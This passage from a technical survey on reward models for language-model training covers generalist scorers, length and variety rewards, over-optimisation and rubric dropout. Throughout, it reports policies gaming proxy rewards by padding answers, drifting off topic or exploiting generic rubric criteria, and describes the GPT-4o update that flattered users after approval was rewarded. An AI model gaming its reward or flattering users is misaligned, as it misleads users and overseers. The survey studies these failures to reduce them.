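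Scale did not help on tests of subjective preference, which were labelled by chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. The loss soon levelled off or rose. Wang and colleagues think style is part of the reason. As training went on, the reward model relied less on length and formatting, while some of the people and models that labelled the tests still favoured long answers. Correcting for style made the 72-billion-parameter model look better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't help. When people's preferences conflict, a single reward model can't match all of them, however much data it is trained on.

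The result that fits the argument from breadth least well came from a preliminary test of data sources, in which researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on different forums and tested them on five sets of general preferences. The model trained on all of Stack Exchange averaged 71.7%, and one trained only on its mathematics board averaged 71.6%. Models trained on Reddit and Quora, which also cover a wide range of subjects, averaged about 62% and 63%. The choice of site mattered far more than the range of topics. The underlying language model had already been trained on a wide range of text, which may be why a narrow set of preferences was enough.

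Training on broad preferences also improved later fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators scored 65.9 on Arena-Hard when it chose the best of 64 responses. Training it on the forum data before fine-tuning raised the score to 70.3. With 800,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, the gain shrank from 4.4 points to 2.2. Most of the experiments measured ranking or selection. The team also reports gains of 4% to 8% on internal tests after reinforcement learning, but these tests compared finished policies and don't show how a gold reward changed during training.

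### Scorers that judge in words

An ordinary reward model is a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a number. A generative reward model outputs its judgement as text instead. In the simplest version, it takes a prompt and two responses and outputs "A" or "B". Other versions generate a critique first.

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reward models with the simplest generative kind, training versions of each on 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons from the same general collection. With either amount of data, the ordinary model did better on new pairs from that collection, while the generative model did better on RewardBench, which has different prompts and responses. The table gives accuracies for the larger training set, including on HHH, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

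| Reward model | Same collection | RewardBench | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 billion parameters | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative, 8 billion parameters | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Ordinary, 3 billion parameters | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Generative, 3 billion parameters | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

The researchers suggest that the ordinary training objective makes it easy to overfit, whereas reading an instruction and two responses together is a harder and more varied task. The generative model's task is also closer to what the language model was originally trained to do. Both kinds of model were trained on equally broad preference data, so breadth cannot explain the generative model's advantage on unfamiliar text.

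The full GRAM method adds an earlier stage in which the model learns to write pairs of responses, without labels for which is better. This allows a cleaner test of breadth, because the researchers could vary the data in the first stage while keeping its quantity at 100,000 pairs. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. Broad data helped a great deal, but data from the target task helped more. Accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% with general data that included no summaries, 71.6% with general data that included some, and 74.7% with only summaries.

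GRAM gives its judgement as a single letter. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter scorer that explains its judgements in writing. Given a prompt and any number of responses, it writes principles for judging them, applies those principles in a critique, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, the scorer received a reward of +1 when it put the right response first and −1 otherwise. The same scorer is used for every task, but its criteria are specific to the prompt, much as in a rubric.

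Because each run can produce different principles, the researchers ran the scorer up to 32 times and added the scores. They also trained a second model to recognise poor critiques and used it to count only the better half of the runs. The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with an ordinary reward model built from the same base model and, as far as possible, the same data.

| Scorer | RewardBench | Human votes | Checkable answers | RMB | Average |
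|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 runs | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The written principles seem to help, since removing them cut one run's average from 69.9 to 67.5. But the ordinary model was still better at predicting human votes and recognising correct answers.

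With random sampling, adding up 32 runs raised DeepSeek-GRM's average score from 67.9 for a single run to 71.0. If a scorer chose correctly between two responses 68% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote of 31 runs would be correct about 98% of the time. DeepSeek-GRM must therefore repeat many of its mistakes across runs, and a policy can learn to exploit repeated mistakes. Liu and colleagues measured only ranking accuracy and left the scorer's use in reinforcement learning to future work.

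### Interference between domains

Training on several tasks at once can make a scorer worse at some of them. Suppose the gradient of the loss on task e is g_e, and the weight on that task is λ_e. After one small step of size η on the combined loss, the loss on task e changes by about

−η [λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d (g_e · g_d)],

where the sum runs over the other tasks d. The first term in the brackets is progress from the task's own data. The second is the effect of the other tasks, which is harmful when their gradients point the other way. For example, let both weights be 1, the mathematics gradient have length 1, and the safety gradient have length 2 and a cosine of −0.6 with the mathematics gradient. The bracket is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the loss on mathematics rises even as the combined loss falls.

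In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in scorers with 7 billion parameters that write a critique before choosing a response. The training data had about 25,000 comparisons each for mathematics, code and safety. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 83.9% after training on mathematics alone and 84.7% after adding code, but 81.8% after adding safety as well.

Their remedy is to train a specialist for each domain and then merge the specialists into one new model. The new model writes a critique, and the specialist for that domain assigns a probability to each token. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gives it a higher probability than the new model does, and less likely if the specialist gives it a lower one. The table shows average accuracy on 16 tests across the three domains for two base models. The last column gives the results when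 each specialist is tested only on its own domain.

| Base model | Before training | Mixed training | Merged specialists | Separate specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.1% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 75.1% |

Merging beat mixed training by 3 to 4 points, but interference probably explains only part of the gap. Mixed training rewarded only the final verdict, whereas merging gave feedback on every token. Merging also gave the specialists written criteria for their domains, which accounted for 1.7 points across 12 of the tests. The mixed-training experiment included a run on mathematics alone, where no other domain could interfere, and it still scored three points below the mathematics specialist's 86.9%.

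Outside the three training domains, neither the merged model nor mixed training had consistently higher ranking accuracy. When choosing between two pieces of creative writing, the merged model was right 65.0% of the time, against 67.7% for mixed training. On a harder creative-writing test, where the preferred response had to beat every alternative, the merged model scored 52.3% and mixed training 47.0%. On ordinary chat, the merged model scored 61.0%, while mixed training scored 58.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 59.4%.

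Training on mathematics alone also lowered average accuracy on safety from 59.9% to 56.3%, although mathematics votes from Stack Exchange had transferred well to general preferences. The labels may explain the difference. Forum users can vote for an answer because it is clear, patient or complete, but most of the mathematics pairs that Su and colleagues used came from problems with checkable answers. If so, the range of qualities that the labels reflect matters more than the range of topics.

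### Different preferences for the same task

Even a reward model with very broad training may learn what people prefer on average and miss what one user has asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses. The responses in each set answer the same question but differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that called for that style. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The reward model has to give the highest score to the response that fits the prompt.

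The most accurate of 24 reward models picked the best of four responses 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. It was a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four responses at once. An ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 49.16%. This smaller model was right in about 70% of comparisons between two responses, but to pick the best of four it had to score that response above all three others.

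The ordinary model gave the same ranking for three paraphrases of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the larger model. This seems to conflict with the GRAM results, but most of the generative scorers here were general-purpose models that followed instructions and had not been trained as reward models.

The result is a reason for caution about existing general scorers, but it doesn't show that specialised ones would do better, because Zhou and Li didn't test any scorer fitted to these preferences. Language models wrote all the responses and the rewritten prompts, so the test may not reflect how real users express their wishes. It measures how well scorers rank and select among four fixed responses, without any policy training.

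### Optimising against a general scorer

Of the developers of these scorers, only GRAM's tracked a stand-in for true quality while optimising against their scorer. Wang and colleagues used a separate reward model, trained on another set of preferences, as this stand-in, or gold reward. In best-of-n with up to 244 samples, the gold reward for the competing scorers began to fall beyond about 3 nats, or roughly 54 samples, while GRAM largely avoided this decline.

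The scorers differed more in reinforcement learning. With GRAM, the proxy and gold rewards both rose during training, whereas with the other scorers the gold reward started falling early while the proxy reward kept rising. GPT-4 then compared the policies with a fixed reference model. The starting policy won 4.6% of the comparisons, the policy trained against a plain generative scorer won 6.8%, and the policy trained against GRAM won 12.6%.

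Part of the improvement came from label smoothing, which treats each preference label as slightly uncertain. If g is the gap between the scores for "A" and "B", and A is the preferred response, the loss becomes

−log σ(g) + εg.

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which always falls as the gap widens. The second grows with the gap, so with ε at 0.1, as in GRAM, the total loss is lowest when g is log 9, or about 2.2. A wider gap raises the loss, which discourages extreme confidence. Adding label smoothing to the plain generative scorer raised the win rate from 6.8% to 8.8%. The remaining gain, to 12.6%, probably came from the first training stage, which used unlabelled responses.

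GRAM and its competitors learned from the same labelled preferences. The experiment therefore shows that how a general reward model is trained can delay or reduce over-optimisation, but it doesn't test whether preferences from more tasks would do the same. Testing that would require training some reward models on one task and others on many, with equal numbers of comparisons, and recording a gold reward as a policy trains against each model.

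## Are length, variety and coherence safe things to reward?

Length, variety and coherence are all good in moderation, but none of them alone remains a good reward when training maximises it. Combinations work much better. In the closest test so far, one combination kept improving responses for thousands of training steps, but only after the researchers stopped rewarding length on questions with a fixed answer.

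### Three measures and their loopholes

A short program can count the words in a response. It can measure variety by dividing the number of different trigrams (runs of three consecutive words) by the total number. "The cat sat on the mat the cat sat" has seven trigrams, six of them different, so it scores 0.86.

Coherence is harder to measure with a formula. A common substitute is relevance to the question, which an embedding model can estimate. The model turns the question and the response into two lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score. A judge model can instead mark each sentence as relevant or irrelevant, or rate the coherence of the whole response.

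All three measures are easy to exploit. Padding a reply raises its word count. Random words get a near-perfect trigram score, and so does any three-word reply. A reply that restates the question without answering it should still get a high similarity score.

Researchers met this problem before RLHF, when they trained translation and summarisation systems by rewarding them for sharing words with a reference text. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the systems learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Measures that compared meaning instead of words greatly reduced the problem.

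### How much of the gain is length

Preference training usually makes responses longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the training's apparent benefit comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on general questions from WebGPT, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and conversations from the synthetic dataset RLCD.

The researchers first compared responses of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2% of the rise in reward came from higher scores at the same length. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where the starting policy already wrote answers close to the length limit.

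They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|.

Here len(y) is the response's length in tokens and L is the target length, set between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. With a target of 156, a response of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, while responses of 78 and 234 tokens both get 0.5.

The table shows how often a panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred each method's responses to the starting policy's. Average lengths in tokens are in brackets.

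| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the gain. But longer text alone was not enough, since the two methods in the bottom rows wrote longer responses on WebGPT and RLCD and did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive text, so the policy has to reach the target length by adding description. The annotators may also favour long answers, which would inflate the results of every method in the table.

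The length bias was much stronger in the reward models than in the preference labels. Always picking the longer response would have matched the labels only 56% to 63% of the time. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and the pairs they learned to rank confidently were mainly those in which the longer response was preferred.

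Balancing the training pairs by length worked well on Stack Exchange. The policy's answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148, and the annotators preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right on only 52.6% of pairs, so it had apparently learned little besides length.

Not every reward model favours length. Refusals are short and usually harmless, and when the researchers trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores fell slightly with length. The policy trained against it did not write longer responses.

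### Taking length out of the reward

If length is a bad guide to quality, a developer can try to remove it. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Their sum goes into the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so together they have to explain people's choices. A second loss separates them:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. Minimising it pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. A third loss keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. During reinforcement learning, the developer discards the length score and uses only the quality score.

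The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and rated by volunteers. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while held-out accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. On comparisons where the preferred response was shorter, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%.

That is still worse than chance. This may be because the batches mix prompts, so the quality score can be unrelated to length across the batch and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same question.

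GPT-4 and a group of eight students both preferred the policies trained on the separated quality score to policies trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. The policies were matched for average response length, which makes this better evidence than an ordinary win rate, though the students saw only 60 prompts per comparison.

A penalty is simpler but less reliable. Singhal and colleagues found that penalising length often stopped the reward from rising. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, 2025) had more success penalising answers that were much longer than the reasoning before them. They trained Qwen3 policies to reason before answering, and a 72-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers to open-ended requests. Without the penalty, answers grew quickly while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

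Their penalty starts when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and rises steadily to its maximum at 2,048. A smaller term discourages answers over 1,024 tokens. With both in place, answers and reasoning grew together. However, a policy can avoid most of the penalty by reasoning for longer, even if the extra reasoning isn't useful.

The penalty also failed when the researchers trained only on open-ended requests. Answers and reasoning both suddenly got longer after about 50 steps, and they stopped the run at around step 150. Training was stable when they mixed in mathematics and science questions with checkable answers. Padding remains a problem in newer work, and longer answers accounted for part of the unbacked reward in the 2026 runs by Wang, Du and colleagues.

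### Reverse reward engineering

Kim and Seo (2024) instead rewarded length deliberately in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*. They built a reward from simple formulas to find out which broad qualities could stand in for a strong reward model. They counted a formula as a success if the gold reward kept rising as the policy trained against it. They call this "reverse reward engineering".

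Their reward has four ingredients. For a query x, a response ŷ and a reference answer y:

- Length incentive: LI(ŷ) = number of words in ŷ / 100
- Repetition penalty: RP(ŷ) = different trigrams in ŷ / all trigrams in ŷ
- Query relevance: QR(x, ŷ) = M(x) · M(ŷ)
- Reference answer relevance: AR(y, ŷ) = M(y) · M(ŷ)

M is an embedding model called Contriever. Despite its name, the repetition penalty is a score that is higher for less repetitive text. GPT-4 sorted the queries into open-ended ones, which allow many different answers, and closed-ended ones, which need a consistent or constrained answer. The final reward is

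- LI(ŷ) · RP(ŷ) · QR(x, ŷ) for an open-ended query, and
- RP(ŷ) · F(AR(y, ŷ)) for a closed-ended query,

where F rescales the similarity score to the same range as the length incentive.

One of the open-ended queries was "How can I make a good first impression?" The table shows scores for three invented responses to it, with invented relevance values.

| Response | LI | RP | QR | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
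| 200 words of good advice | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| The same 200 words, twice | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| The same advice, then 200 words on another subject | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Copying text doesn't raise the reward, because LI times RP is roughly the number of different trigrams divided by 100. Drifting off the subject can still increase it, because doubling the length more than offsets any loss of relevance smaller than half.

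Suppose the query is closed-ended, such as how many films are in the Fast and Furious series, and F multiplies an answer's similarity to the reference by 4. A correct ten-word answer with a similarity of 0.9 gets a reward of 3.6, and a 300-word history of the series with a similarity of 0.5 gets 2.0. Under the open-ended formula, with a query relevance of 0.8 for both, the short answer would get 0.08 and the history 2.4.

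Kim and Seo trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO for up to 5,000 steps on prompts from the HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm datasets. Every 1,000 steps, they measured the gold reward on 805 other prompts using Starling, a 34-billion-parameter reward model.

With length as the only reward, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 steps and then fell steadily while the proxy reward kept climbing. On AlpacaFarm, training eventually broke down. Adding the repetition penalty made the decline much smaller, and adding query relevance as well removed the decline on HH-RLHF but not on AlpacaFarm. Only the version that branched by query type raised the gold reward steadily on both datasets, though more slowly at first. Query relevance alone failed in much the same way as length alone.

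The next table shows win rates against an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4. The last column shows how well the AlpacaFarm policies did on 119 other language tasks, measured by how closely the wording of their answers matched reference answers. UltraRM is a 13-billion-parameter learned reward model.

| Reward | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Average tokens, HH-RLHF | Win rate, AlpacaFarm | Other tasks, AlpacaFarm |
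|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.9% | 126 | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| LI | 16.9% | 351 | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| LI · RP | 20.3% | 285 | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| LI · RP · QR | 23.2% | 305 | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Branching reward | 23.4% | 243 | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| UltraRM | 28.0% | 213 | 34.1% | 28.8 |
| Starling (the gold model) | 29.1% | 220 | 44.0% | 17.3 |

The branching reward was the only one that improved the win rate on AlpacaFarm without harming the other tasks. Its win rate was about four points lower than when the same qualities were rewarded on every query. In one sample output, the policy trained with branching gave three antonyms of a word when asked for three, whereas the one trained without it produced a long list that included "honoring" and "praising", which were not antonyms.

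Simple formulas therefore came surprisingly close to learned reward models, and on AlpacaFarm the branching reward beat UltraRM on both measures. This is the strongest result in favour of rewarding broad qualities directly, but the branching reward also depends on question-specific information. On closed-ended queries, it compares the response with an answer to that question. The same kind of information made prompt-specific rubrics effective for Gunjal and colleagues.

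A control experiment helps separate the two effects. When the researchers assigned query types at random, the score on other tasks was 28.4, compared with 22.6 without branching and 34.9 with the correct types. Roughly half of the recovery seems to come from having access to some reference answers, and the rest from using them on the right queries.

Starling, the gold model, is also a questionable standard. Training directly against it gave the highest win rates but cut the score on other tasks from 34.9 to 17.3. A steadily rising gold reward shows that the formulas match what Starling scores highly, including fairly long and relevant answers, but not that people would agree. Kim and Seo note that results might be entirely different on prompts involving reasoning, code or harmlessness.

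They also extended training to 10,000 steps for two stronger starting policies, Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The gold reward still generally rose, with some fluctuation, but it levelled off after about 5,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger. The win rate rose by 5 to 6 points for both.

### Why a length reward worked in one study and failed in another

Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone worked about as well as using a learned reward, while Kim and Seo found that it soon did harm. The results probably differ mainly because of the amount of training. Singhal and colleagues usually stopped after 150 to 200 steps and never went beyond 400. Kim and Seo also saw an improvement at their first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps, and the decline came later. The step counts aren't quite comparable because Singhal and colleagues used larger batches,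 but even their longest runs covered only about 26,000 responses.

The two length rewards also have different shapes. The one that worked peaks at a target length, so a policy that overshoots loses reward, while the one that failed grows with length without limit. Nobody has trained with the target version for thousands of steps, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the target and how much from stopping early.

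The studies also measured success differently. Even after the gold reward had fallen, the length-trained policy had an adjusted win rate of 67.5% against its starting policy on Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. On a third benchmark, which scores each response on its own, the same policy's score dropped from 3.9 to 3.4 out of 10. Researchers who relied only on pairwise win rates could easily have missed the damage.

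The starting length also seems to matter. Kim and Seo's starting policy on HH-RLHF averaged 126 tokens, and training against the gold model raised the average to 220. The starting policy in the *ODIN* experiments already averaged 220. Rewarding length makes more sense when a policy's responses are too short, and a developer who keeps the same reward once they are long enough will get padding.

### Variety across responses

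The trigram score measures variety within one response, so a model can score well and still give every user the same answer. Measuring variety across responses requires comparing several answers to the same prompt, which a reward that scores each response separately cannot do. Such a reward would give an excellent joke full marks every time the policy repeated it.

Preference training can reduce this second kind of variety even when people disagree about which response is better. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting policy gives each answer half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies A's odds by e^(0.41/β), so it gives A 60% of the time when β is 1 and about 98% of the time when β is 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*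 (2025) proves a general version of this result and attributes the loss of variety to the KL term. Its remedy, Soft Preference Learning, lets a developer control variety separately from how closely the policy follows its starting point.

Measurements confirm the loss of variety, but preference training causes only part of it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released every stage of training. They measured semantic variety as the average distance between the embeddings of two responses. The table shows the change at each stage across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the original model's variety.

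| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost the most variety when they were trained to imitate example answers. Think lost more than Instruct at this stage, possibly because its examples came from just two other models. The preference stage, DPO, then removed 23 points of variety from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little variety left. A third version, which skipped both stages and was trained only with reinforcement learning, mostly on automatically checked rewards, kept 93% of its variety.

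Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it consisted of different wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct responses, about 83% of the drop in variety remained on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

On story prompts, Think's semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for varied wording, which counts different word sequences, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The wording score alone would have hidden the loss of variety in meaning. Judges still preferred Think's stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories had become more alike.

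Variety within each response can increase while variety across responses decreases. The survey *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that Lake and colleagues (2025) found this in aligned models, which fit several perspectives into one longer response while their responses become more similar to one another. Rewarding variety within a response could therefore encourage longer answers without giving users a wider choice.

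To reward variety across responses, the scorer has to compare them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called Darling. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human labels decides which of them are essentially the same. The reward is

quality × share of the other responses that are different.

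In their example, the policy writes four jokes about programming, and two use the same pun on "bug". Each of these differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its variety score is 2/3. The other two jokes score 1. If all four have a quality score of 0.9, the repeated jokes earn 0.6 and the others 0.9. Training then makes the repeated pun less likely, whereas a reward for quality alone would treat all four equally.

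The researchers compared Darling with ordinary GRPO, using the same quality reward and 10,000 prompts from real conversations. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of distinct answers on a test of novelty fell from 5.28 to 2.08 with ordinary training but rose to 5.49 with Darling. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.9% to 48.7% with ordinary training and to 55.2% with Darling. A 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, so rewarding variety did not reduce quality on these tests.

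Multiplying the scores probably helps, because a merely odd response earns little if its quality score is low, but one published example is less reassuring. A user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said they didn't need the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After Darling training, it named three different shops in four answers but justified each choice at length, despite the user's request. The explanations made the answers more distinct, but the quality reward may have caused them, and one example isn't enough to tell. Li and colleagues did not track a gold reward during training.

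Other methods change which responses DPO learns from. DivPO uses the most unusual good response as the preferred one and the least unusual poor response as the rejected one. In the same comparison, it kept 4.34 distinct answers but reached a win rate of only 43.5%. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes further variants that treat similarly good responses as ties.

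Like length, variety across responses is worth rewarding on some prompts and harmful on others. A request for baby names should get varied answers, but a question about a drug dose should get the same answer every time.

### User approval

User approval is an even broader signal than length, because people can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to any response on any subject. But OpenAI's experience with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, suggests that approval is no safer to reward than a formula, even though it comes directly from users.

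OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

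This can happen without any change to the primary reward itself. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward but 2 points higher on user approval. With weights of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on approval, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a weak check on a model trained partly to be liked, because the trial and the training can reward the same flattery.

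OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company's early assessment was that several changes together caused the problem. It still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company would still be measuring approval, only later, and a user can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

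## Are criteria that repeat across prompts exploited more?

A criterion such as "well organised" can appear in the rubric for every prompt, whereas "names non-contrast CT as the most sensitive scan" applies to a single question. Repetition probably makes some shortcuts more rewarding, but nobody has measured whether judges over-credit repeated criteria more than other criteria. The closest experiments suggest that lenient judges and gaps in the rubric are bigger problems, and both affect prompt-specific criteria too.

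### The fixed-target argument

Large sets of rubrics usually contain many generic criteria because it is hard to keep every criterion specific and checkable across tens of thousands of prompts. *Rubric Dropout* argues that these criteria give the policy a fixed target. Once the policy finds a shortcut that satisfies one of them, training rewards that shortcut at every later step and on every prompt that shares the criterion. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary might earn the point for organisation whatever the rest of the answer contains.

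Suppose 10,000 prompts each have 20 equally weighted criteria, and one criterion for every prompt is "well organised". A trick that satisfies this criterion adds 0.05 to the reward on all 10,000 prompts. A false claim about one scan that happens to fool the judge adds 0.05 on a single prompt, which the policy sees once per pass through the data. The policy is therefore much more likely to discover the trick, and training is much more likely to reinforce it.

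People who favour broad criteria can reply that a criterion checked on many prompts is harder to satisfy by accident. A policy might guess the right scan without knowing any medicine, but it can't organise 10,000 different answers well by luck. A developer can also test how the judge applies one general criterion to hundreds of responses, but doing the same for each of the other 190,000 criteria in the example is impractical.

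Which argument is right depends on how the judge errs. If its mistakes about organisation are random, they largely cancel out across prompts, and the policy gets the most reward by organising its answers well. But if the judge always accepts bullet points as good organisation, the error accumulates each time the criterion repeats.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a fixed rubric is the problem, changing it during training should help. *Rubric Dropout* tests this on Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on medical and science prompts whose rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, the researchers also graded the policy's answers to new prompts with both GPT-4o-mini, for a proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per token, for a gold score.

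The medical run mentioned earlier, in which the gold score fell after step 240 while the proxy score kept rising, used the 8-billion-parameter policy and the full rubrics. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. A stricter gold judge would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone would not make its scores fall while the proxy score rose. The researchers can't rule out that the gold judge's errors changed as the policy's style did.

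Their remedy removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. With m_j equal to 1 if criterion j stays and 0 if it goes, the reward becomes

r(x, y) = Σ m_j w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ m_j w_j.

All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same random selection of criteria. GRPO compares responses within this group, so if each had its own selection, a response could score higher because its criteria were easier. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

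The table shows gold scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size | Medical, full rubric | Medical, 30% dropped | Medical, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

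Dropping criteria raised the gold score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. In most settings the peak score barely changed, so the method mainly slowed the later decline. Even with half the criteria dropped, the largest science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak. A developer who could measure the gold score regularly would have done better by stopping training at the peak.

The medical gains are uncertain because almost every figure comes from a single run. A second run of the setting with the largest medical gain, the 4-billion-parameter policy at 50% dropout, scored 23.1, no better than training on the full rubric. The science gains for the largest policy are more convincing because they are bigger and appeared at both dropout rates.

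The researchers also tried the opposite approach in medicine, giving extra weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differed most. The gold score was 27.0, below the 28.2 for the full rubric. They suspect the extra weight put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

### Why dropping criteria might help

Dropout makes the reward noisier for responses that lead their group on only one criterion. Suppose two responses both beat their group's average by 0.6 points, before GRPO rescales the scores. Response A's lead comes entirely from one criterion, while response B leads by 0.1 on each of six. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 0.3. But A's lead is either 0.6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, while B's has a standard deviation of only 0.12. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks aimed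 at a single criterion, though they present this only as intuition.

The noise doesn't single out repeated criteria, however. Each prompt gets its own random selection, so a criterion shared by 100 prompts in a batch still counts on about 50 of them, give or take 5, and a trick that satisfies it still raises the reward at every step. A criterion that belongs to one prompt is either kept or dropped, so its reward becomes much noisier. If noise were the whole explanation, dropout would hold back learning on prompt-specific criteria more than on generic ones, which is the opposite of what the fixed-target argument requires. GRPO's rescaling may matter more, because when the criterion that most separates the responses is dropped, it gives full weight to the smaller differences on the remaining criteria.

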